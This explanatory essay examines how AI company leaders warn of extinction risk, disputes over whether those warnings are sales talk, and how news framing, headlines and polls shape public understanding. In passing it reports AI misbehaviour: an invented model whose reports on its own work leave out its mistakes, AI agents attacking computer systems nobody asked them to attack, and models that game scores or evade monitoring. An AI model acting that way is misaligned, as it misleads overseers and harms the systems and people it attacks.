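# How AI Company Leaders Talk About Existential Risk, and How News Coverage Shapes Public Understanding of AGI

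## Terms and ideas needed to follow the subject

Several people who run or work for the leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could end humanity. Most people learn of these warnings through news reports, often from a headline alone, so what they learn depends on choices that reporters and editors make. Communication scholars have studied such choices for decades, mostly on other subjects, and many of their terms also apply to coverage of AI.

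A case from September 2026 shows how a warning from an AI researcher can reach the news. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and explained why on the social platform X. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. The Associated Press (AP), a wire service whose reports other outlets reprint, reported the story. *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) covers the posts alongside that summer's safety incidents, a senator's reaction and sceptics' view that such warnings serve as advertising.

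Editors gave the AP story different headlines. MPR News ran it under the sober title *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Fortune's headline described a researcher alarmed by what he saw in three years "at the lab", but Huamani's text spreads those years over two companies, and Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Outlets that wrote their own stories chose starker headlines, such as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End*. NDTV's headline left out that Coxon was describing what AI's builders believe.

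Finally, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73 percent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It is hard to tell whether Coxon's posts influenced that answer. A claim can change when the speaker phrases it, when a newsroom reports it, when an editor writes the headline and when a reader interprets it. A poll measures only the resulting opinion, which also reflects everything else the reader has heard.

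### Existential risk, AGI and p(doom)

An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanently impossible to overthrow would count, even if it killed nobody. A terrible war would not count if civilisation recovered from it, because the loss would not be permanent.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental tasks. No agreed test for it exists, so claims that it is near or already here are hard to settle. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Many of the warnings concern how AI could go from one to the other through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Progress could then become too fast for people to control. Alignment is the work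 of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's warning but, as NDTV reported, called the risk from present models low; his fear was of superintelligence. Headlines that say only "AI" don't distinguish superintelligence from the chatbots people use now.

P(doom) is the field's half-joking shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hubinger gave an estimate in the same exchange: "I personally think it is >10 per cent within the next decade."

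A p(doom) of 10 percent can only express how likely one person thinks catastrophe is, given the arguments that person finds convincing. An insurer can calculate the chance of a house fire by counting fires in many houses, but nobody has a count of civilisations that built superintelligence. A p(doom) also can't be checked the way a weather forecaster's probabilities can. Over a few years, it should rain on about a tenth of the days the forecaster marked 10 percent, and if it rains on half of them, the forecaster is bad at the job. Extinction offers no such series of outcomes. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and humanity survives. The first gave survival a probability of 0.90 and the second gave it 0.99, so the outcome favours the second researcher by a factor of 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, which is very weak evidence.

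The number is still informative, because a speaker who gives one commits to more than a speaker who says "could", and shows how seriously someone close to the work takes the danger. But two people who both say 10 percent may have different deadlines or different catastrophes in mind, and one of them may mean the figure to apply only "if somebody builds superintelligence". These conditions are easy to lose when others repeat the figure. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Straits Times report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, has Hubinger saying that there was a more than 10 per cent chance of such an event within a decade. It attributes the figure to Hubinger but omits the words "I personally think", so a reader could easily take it for a scientist's finding.

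### The companies

Three companies, which people in the field call "labs", come up often in this subject. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research group and released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. "Lab leaders" are the companies' chief executives, founders and chief scientists. Coxon and Hubinger are researchers, who have less power over a company's direction and usually less practice with the press.

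Fear of AGI was part of the reason for founding these companies. The usual explanation for why they are building it anyway, as Fortune (2026) summarised it in Anthropic's case, is that no competitor will act as responsibly, so the careful company has the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. This reasoning holds only if someone will build AGI whatever the careful company does, and if that company stays careful once it has joined the race. Coxon disagreed with his employer, Anthropic, on the second point. He told Axios, in remarks that Mint reported, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected that pressure to race would force any company to cut corners. Money is another explanation, and a company can have both motives. Huamani noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in September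 2026.

### Framing

The sociologist Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974) is the classic account of frames. For Goffman, a frame is a person's understanding of what is going on in a situation. Someone who sees two boys wrestling on a lawn takes it for a game or a fight, usually without thinking about it, and walks on or steps in accordingly. People need frames in this sense to understand anything at all, and having one is not dishonest.

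News scholars adopted the word "frame" and gave it a more deliberate sense. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. By doing this, a writer can define a problem, name its causes, pass moral judgment and propose a remedy. Entman's example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and endorsed American support for the other side.

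The same four functions apply to news about AI. In an invented example, a company named Larkfield delays the release of a new model because testers found that the model's reports on its own work left out its mistakes. Two reporters with the same facts could write the story as follows.

| Function | Story framed as loss of control | Story framed as a business race |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | AI systems are becoming hard to supervise | Larkfield is losing its lead |
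| Naming the cause | Training methods that nobody fully understands | A slow and over-cautious testing process |
| Judging | Larkfield is reckless to build such systems | Larkfield's managers are letting investors down |
| Proposing a remedy | A halt until outsiders can inspect the model | Faster tests and an early release date |

Real stories seldom do all of these jobs. Entman pointed out that a text may leave some of them undone, and that one sentence may do two.

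What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman observed that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news offered two remedies, either war soon or sanctions first, with war probably to follow. Reporters covered the dispute between supporters of each but rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A report can therefore follow every rule of balance even when nobody quoted in it challenges the frame. In the Larkfield story, a reporter could quote one expert who wants a six-month halt and another who wants three months, without mentioning the view that the omission was an ordinary software fault.

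Entman argued that frames exist in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the wider culture, and warned against inferring the frames in one from those in another. Readers bring their own ideas to a story, so they may miss a point the writer stressed or focus on one the writer played down. Finding a frame in a hundred articles does not by itself show what their readers think.

Researchers use "framing" in two senses. The first, equivalence framing, means stating the same fact in different words. The standard example, which Entman retells, comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none, which also averages 200 saved. With the options worded as lives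 saved, 72 percent chose the certain programme. Only 22 percent chose it when the researchers described it as a programme under which 400 people would die.

Emphasis framing means stressing different aspects of an issue. In Druckman's (2001) example, people's opinions of a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they hear of it as a matter of free speech or of public safety, which are different but real considerations. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar write that researchers vary the content of the message in emphasis framing, but vary the presentation of logically equivalent information in equivalence framing.

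The difference between equivalence and emphasis framing affects what a change of opinion means. People are inconsistent if they prefer a programme under one wording and reject it under an equivalent one. But someone who grows warier of a rally after reading about public safety may simply have learned something. Druckman concluded in his review that, isolated lapses aside, citizens use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. For AI, an example of equivalence framing would be describing the same risk as "a 10 percent chance that everyone dies" or "a 90 percent chance that this does not happen". Most framing in the news is emphasis framing, such as choosing whether to present extinction or corporate rivalry as the main point of Coxon's posts. Cutting "its builders believe AI could kill us all" down to "AI could kill us all" is not equivalence framing, because the builders could believe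 this and be wrong.

### Agenda-setting and standing

Agenda-setting is when more news coverage of an issue makes people think the issue is more important. It differs from framing, which concerns the angle of coverage. The term comes from Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who published a study in 1972 of 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked the voters which issues mattered most and measured how much attention local and national news gave to each. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.9.

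That kind of correlation doesn't show whether news coverage shaped readers' concerns or followed them, since editors also try to print what their readers care about. Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder later provided better evidence by showing people television newscasts they had edited to include more stories on a chosen problem. Viewers came to rate that problem as more important.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, apply agenda-setting to AI: news organisations influence which risks people consider important by emphasising some over others. Judging a risk important is different from judging it probable, so a person who reads ten stories about extinction and one about biased hiring software may rank extinction higher among national problems without thinking it any more likely. Scholars do not always keep these effects separate, and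 Cacciatore and colleagues complain that their field has broadened "framing" so much that it overlaps with agenda-setting and ordinary persuasion.

A person has standing in a news story when reporters quote them as someone whose view counts, rather than just mention them. Huamani's report on the resignation named and quoted Coxon, the United Nations human rights chief Volker Türk and Senator Bernie Sanders, all of whom wanted more caution. Huamani also included the opposing suspicion, that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, but attributed it to unnamed "skeptics", so none of them had standing. This did not make the report false or unfair, but a reader would learn the names on only one side.

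### What each kind of evidence can prove

Content analysis is the coding of a sample of news items by fixed rules so that topics, tones or frames can be counted. Before counting anything, Allaham and colleagues searched a database of online news for 40 AI-related terms and collected 921,057 links from outlets in six countries, covering January 2022 to October 2024. Removing press-release sites and news aggregators left 178,172. Many of those pages were no longer online or were behind paywalls, and the researchers could retrieve the text of only 31,252, or 17.5 percent. They then labelled 300 articles by hand according to whether each described an effect of AI on people or society, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o model label the same 300. The model scored 0.82 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, so they used it to label the rest.

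Each of these steps affects the result. Researchers can learn little about newspapers that charge for access from a sample without paywalled articles. If the rules give a passing mention the same weight as a front-page argument, the results will misstate what readers notice, an error Entman criticised in content analysis generally. Researchers who do the work well learn what the coverage contained, but not how it affected anyone.

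To test whether a text changes people's opinions, researchers need a survey experiment, in which randomly chosen groups read different texts and then answer the same questions. Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem has this form. Because chance alone decides who reads what, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics, prior fear of AI and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the text caused the difference. No other method discussed here supports a claim about cause so directly. Its weakness is that the result may not hold outside the survey. Participants read a text because someone asked them to, usually once, and answer within minutes. At home they might have scrolled past it or read a rebuttal the next day, and an effect measured immediately may be gone within a week.

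An opinion poll questions a sample of the population at one point in time. It can estimate how many people would give a certain answer to a certain wording. Pollsters also frame the issue through their choice of wording, which can affect the answers a good deal. Entman cites a survey on AIDS in which a majority supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

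Polls are weakest at showing what caused a change in opinion, which is easy to forget when results shift from one poll to the next. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey that The Straits Times reported, 39 percent of 1,277 adults said in September 2026 that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36 percent in August. Coxon resigned between the two polls, but the rise may not reflect a real change in opinion. In simple random samples of that size, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly four points, and recruiting respondents online adds other sources of error. Even a larger rise would have had several possible causes, including the companies' own calls for a slowdown, which 69 percent of respondents said they had followed. Interviewing the same people before and after an event, and asking what they had read, would rule out some causes but not all, since people who seek out news about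 AI may already be growing more worried.

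## What the heads of AI companies say about extinction, and the dispute over their motives

In February 2015, before he ran an AI company, Sam Altman warned that AI could end humanity. He was then head of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In a blog post called *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence, his name for superintelligence, "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine could pursue almost any goal better with resources that people are using, so it might wipe them out without malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. But he thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, though less likely to kill everyone, and he found it hard to say whether superhuman machines were ten or a hundred years away. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he discussed the need for regulation.

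At a technology conference that June, Altman said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be great companies. The remark repeated the post's conclusion without its reasoning, and his listeners could easily have taken it for a joke. OpenAI began six months later, with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs.

In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman told an audience of venture investors that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Quoting only that phrase leaves out the best case he had just described, which was almost too good to imagine, and his remark that accidental misuse worried him more in the short term.

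Altman's Senate testimony on 16 May 2023 was milder. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told a Judiciary subcommittee, and he proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out the 2015 post's line about humanity's continued existence, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman answered about jobs. When Gary Marcus, a psychologist testifying beside him, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", but he did not use the word "extinction".

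Two weeks later he signed a statement that did mention extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the statement on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence, the signatories called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", as it should with pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI and who had just left Google.

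The sentence contains no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, which is probably why so many people could sign it. People who wanted to stop AI development and people who wanted a licence to continue could both agree that the risk deserved priority. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Musk signed that letter, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not.

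### Amodei's numbers and essays

Amodei has put numbers on the danger more readily than Altman. On a podcast in 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* later printed that figure beside Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and Musk's up to 20 percent. Hinton's number is for human extinction, but Amodei's wording could also cover a permanent dictatorship or a disaster that most people survive, so the list doesn't show which of the two thinks extinction more likely.

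Amodei's January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology" runs to about 20,000 words and, according to Quartz, covers bioterrorism, autocracy, job market upheaval and the concentration of wealth. Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power and that it was "deeply unclear" whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reported that he also distanced himself from "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and often relied on exaggerated language. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings, but short news items have the least room for the remedies.

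By then Altman's company, OpenAI, was also issuing formal warnings. In November 2025 it wrote that "obviously, no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them (quoted in Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). In the same post, OpenAI raised the possibility of slowing development, a decision that research would inform.

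### The calls to slow down

The proposal to slow AI development became more definite during 2026. In early June, Anthropic called for the industry to slow or suspend development. In late July, Altman said developers might have to hold back voluntarily so that society could catch up. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

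On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace of improvement in AI models. He gave two reasons. He thought recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. Also, that summer a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similarly bad aims could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

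He attached a condition to almost every part of the proposal. Pacing "does not mean halting model training", he wrote, but taking long enough to make models safe and to let outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
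- Democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them for safety would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would be useful now because current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from.

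CNN broadcast an interview with Amodei the same weekend. Anderson Cooper asked whether he shared the fears of Coxon and of Hubinger, whose estimate was above 10 percent, and what his own estimate was. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he declined to give a number. In the answer that NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes at length, he said there was some chance of things going wrong but "it's not all that high". He added that a figure like 10 percent makes the future sound like a roll of the dice. He preferred to say that the chance of disaster is very low on the right path but could be higher than 10 percent on the wrong one.

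Talking about paths is reasonable because the risk depends on what people do, but it omits how likely the speaker thinks each path is, which a single overall estimate takes into account. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of disaster is 1 percent on the right path and 49 percent on the wrong one. Someone who thinks the two paths are equally likely should put the overall risk at the average, 25 percent. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the industry will take the right path should put it at about 6 percent. Both could give Amodei's answer word for word. Viewers could therefore learn that he thinks choices matter a great deal, but not whether he still held to the 25 percent he had given a year earlier, or whether that figure had ever been about extinction.

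The emergency Amodei described in his essay was an attack on the internet within a year, which would be terrible but survivable. In the interview, Cooper asked instead about human extinction, because Coxon had raised it. Amodei's essay gave three steps, each with someone responsible for taking it, but his remedy on CNN was for "the industry to work together". He did repeat one condition from the essay, telling Cooper that going too slowly would also be dangerous because the wrong people would then control the technology.

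News outlets then shortened the answer again. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* opened by reporting that Amodei had "partially agreed" with that notion, and immediately followed with his statement about the right path. The headline in International Business Times had Amodei telling Cooper of his fear that AI "Could Threaten Humanity This Decade". The deadline came from Coxon, and Amodei gave no date in the remarks quoted below the headline.

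Amodei told CBS the same weekend that "for too long the industry lied to people" about the existence of risks. He also said that nobody needed to panic, and that Anthropic would keep releasing more advanced models once it had tested them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

Amodei's rivals answered within hours in posts on X. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI on the same terms. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details were unsettled, The Business Times reported in *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. They did not all mean the same thing by slowing down. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's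 *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman told reporters that month that spending more on safety would "allow us to continue to progress model capability a lot", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Amodei wanted capability to improve more slowly, so a headline saying that all three men called for a slowdown is accurate about their wording but leaves out how their policies differed.

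Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use to train their models, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta openly disagreed and wanted development to continue at full speed. The Straits Times reported this in one sentence near the end of its article. Zuckerberg was urging Washington at the time to help American companies beat their Chinese rivals, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*. President Trump also refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

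### Limits on superintelligence

In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) contrasted that finding with Amodei's essay. The contrast is awkward for Anthropic, but it does not show that Amodei broke a promise, because the only step he had promised to take alone was to give evaluators access. The finding also supports his claim that AI was accelerating its own development. The contrast does show that calling for coordination does little to constrain a company until that coordination exists.

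Amodei (2026) went further at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He again rejected the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposed five principles for a law, including compulsory testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Under his proposal, public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

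A few hours after that essay appeared, on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they asked for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for proof of adequate safeguards before a company passes each threshold. They argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its own future.

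Altman's post on X the same day was more personal. It "is not a natural position for me to be excited about", he wrote, and he ended by saying he loved technology but loved people more. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces the post in full. He left out the proposed measure of intelligence and the complaint, prominent in the company's version, that OpenAI had paused some training in September "at a real competitive cost" without knowing whether its rivals kept to similar standards. Neither text mentions extinction. Altman had written in 2015 about machines that might "kill us all", but in 2026 he wrote about people losing control. A permanent loss of control is still an existential risk, but the phrase is much less frightening and could describe anything from a dictatorship of machines to a company that no longer understands its own software.

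OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is on average. A model that is typically as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better, and researchers usually report the logarithm, called the loss. By Pachocki's figures, the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 with GPT-4 and to below 0.8 in 2026. Perplexity is attractive because it has worked as a measure for years, whereas each new generation of models makes older tests too easy.

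Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the publication of the data but thought the measure too weak to serve as a limit, because developers can make a model far more capable after this first stage of training by rewarding it for completing tasks. He set the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on an index of overall ability that Anthropic uses, where higher is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

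| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan also feared that companies would game the measure and rely more on reward-based training, which can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developers never intended. He wanted to combine several checks, including direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

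By this point the debate had moved far from the sentence of 2023. Altman and Kaplan disagreed about what to measure, and Altman and Amodei disagreed about whether a law or an agreement among companies should set the limits. Diario TI noted that OpenAI had not specified in its text who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. These arguments are harder to put in a headline than a 10 percent chance of death, but readers can learn more from them about what the companies intend to do.

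### The argument that the warnings are sales talk

Many critics think the companies profit from frightening people. Amodei acknowledged this criticism in September, writing that Anthropic had spoken about risk and regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, “doomerism”, or regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means an industry gets the rules governing it written in its own favour.

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology and society, coined the related word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay to describe criticism that accepts and spreads a company's exaggerated account of its product's power. He was writing about academics and journalists who repeated a firm's boasts as reasons for dread instead of hope, whereas a lab leader who issues such a warning is both the supposed critic and the seller.

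The critics seldom set the argument out in full. Put together from their separate versions, it goes like this:

1. To warn that a product might end humanity is to advertise how powerful it is.
2. The impression of power attracts customers and investors.
3. The warnings make lab leaders the experts whom lawmakers consult, and draw attention to imagined future machines and away from present harms.
4. Lab leaders give the warnings in order to gain these advantages.
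5. The public should therefore not treat the warnings as evidence of danger.

In Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball objected mainly that warnings of extinction let the AI industry set the terms of debate. Ball argued that companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things too deep for the rest of us, and that the danger is part of the myth. But he also thought that these men now seem to believe it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a deliberate sales trick. Ball quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". By this account, the industry's enthusiasts and prophets of doom are believed too easily, while other critics are ignored or labelled as sceptics.

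In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, the journalist Karl Bode (2026) said more bluntly that doom talk serves to overstate what companies' software can do, prepare the way for laws that protect them from competition, distance executives from their own bad choices, and distract the public from corruption and failing regulators. He weakened the case by describing Coxon's fear as a belief that software had "gone sentient". The posts that Hindustan Times quoted are about systems that will soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power, and a machine could do both without being conscious.

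David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the charge from the other political side in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Sacks and Bode agree that the fear is a tactic, but Sacks thought it was producing too much regulation, while Bode wrote that no regulation in the public interest had passed or would. Both can be right only if the warnings lead to laws that burden small firms and spare large ones, and showing that requires reading the laws.

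### Testing the premises

A warning of extinction plainly implies that the technology is powerful, but it is less clear whether the warning makes anyone want to buy it. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company did not know how to make it safe. Such a warning would drive an airline's passengers away. With AI, though, the feared harm would come from a later model and would fall on everyone, customer or not, so a business may still buy today's product from a company that fears its next one. Axios wrote that people had widely taken Hubinger's post for either a public-relations blunder or calculated fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. These readings imply opposite effects on Anthropic's business, so they could in principle be tested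 against sales figures.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment. It notes that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but it found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the growth. A simpler explanation, it argues, is that ChatGPT attracted the money and rapid development then made more people worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so anyone who discounts the companies' statements because of their interests has the same reason to be cautious about this paper. The argument still holds up, because investors had a working product to judge and little need for predictions of extinction.

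The critics have a stronger case about who gets heard. Swoboda and colleagues replied that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement, and that many of them had nothing to sell. This shows that the executives were not alone, but they may still have had more influence than the other signatories, since a news editor choosing between Altman and a philosopher will usually put Altman in the headline.

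The dates of the warnings count against a purely commercial explanation. Altman wrote his post ten months before OpenAI existed and nearly eight years before ChatGPT. Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI risk by August 2015, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). He did not found his AI company, xAI, until 2023. Amodei was doing research on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Men who said these things when they had no product to sell probably believed them at the time. But Altman was already an investor in start-ups in 2015, and a fear of superintelligence helped OpenAI recruit its first researchers. The early dates also prove less about later statements, since a person can keep repeating a sincere belief because it has become useful.

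Sacrifices would be better evidence of sincerity, since a warning that costs money is harder to explain as salesmanship. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. The Business Times reported that Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model in 2026 because of its cybersecurity abilities, and Amodei wrote in November that the company had given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, at many points. OpenAI makes a similar claim about its September pause. Apart from Hinton's resignation, these are mostly the companies' own accounts, and an outsider can't easily tell a sacrifice from a delay that had other causes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks the danger is real and Anthropic's precautions are inadequate, judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes does not.

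The companies making these sacrifices were also raising large sums. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was ahead in the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion. xAI had raised $20 billion in one funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. A slowdown that applied to every company would keep the leaders ahead. Amodei presented this as a benefit, saying that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He needed to offer something like this, because no company would agree to a plan that ruined it. But an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly is what competition law exists to prevent, and The Business Times doubted that the authorities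 would allow it.

Lobbying is easier to check than belief, because companies have to put their positions in writing. OpenAI seems to warn about AI's dangers in general while resisting specific rules. This fits the suspicion that the warnings are meant to win goodwill better than the suspicion that they are meant to produce strict laws. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. A month later, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk. The company opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, in 2024, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a company released a model would be "disastrous".

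Anthropic's record is different and harder to interpret. It endorsed a later California law, SB 53, in 2025, and Amodei's November proposals would let outsiders block his own company's models. A company might take these positions because it is sincere or because it expects to bear the cost of compliance more easily than its rivals. But Sacks's version of the charge depends on the burden falling on small firms, and SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

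Proving that AI company leaders have a profit motive would not settle whether their warnings are true. Someone who sells fire extinguishers has a reason to tell people that their kitchen is dangerous, but the kitchen may still have faulty wiring. The motive does affect how strongly a warning counts as evidence. Suppose a lab leader would give a warning nine times in ten if the danger were real and three times in ten if it were not. Hearing the warning should then triple the odds that a listener gives to the danger. If profit would lead the same person to give the warning nine times in ten in either case, hearing it should not change the listener's odds. Proving such a motive would therefore give people reason to ignore the testimony and look at other evidence, but it would not show that the danger is small. Some of that evidence does not depend on trusting Amodei. For instance, METR investigated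 the Hugging Face attack, and people who distrust Anthropic can still debate Kaplan's figures.

If an interest in the outcome disqualifies Amodei, it also disqualifies executives who play down the danger. Huang would lose sales if AI companies trained fewer large models, and Meta would lose the chance to catch up.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

Lab leaders' private statements would be the most useful evidence of their motives. If the warnings are advertising, the leaders should sound more frightened in public than among colleagues. Coxon, a former employee, claimed the reverse, writing that executives express fear in private but "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". His is only one account, but internal messages could confirm or refute it, and lawsuits sometimes make such messages public. Sworn testimony is weaker evidence than it seems. Musk told a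 court in 2026 that he feared a "Terminator outcome", as Attack of the Fanboy reported, but he was suing OpenAI at the time and had a strong motive to present its work as dangerous.

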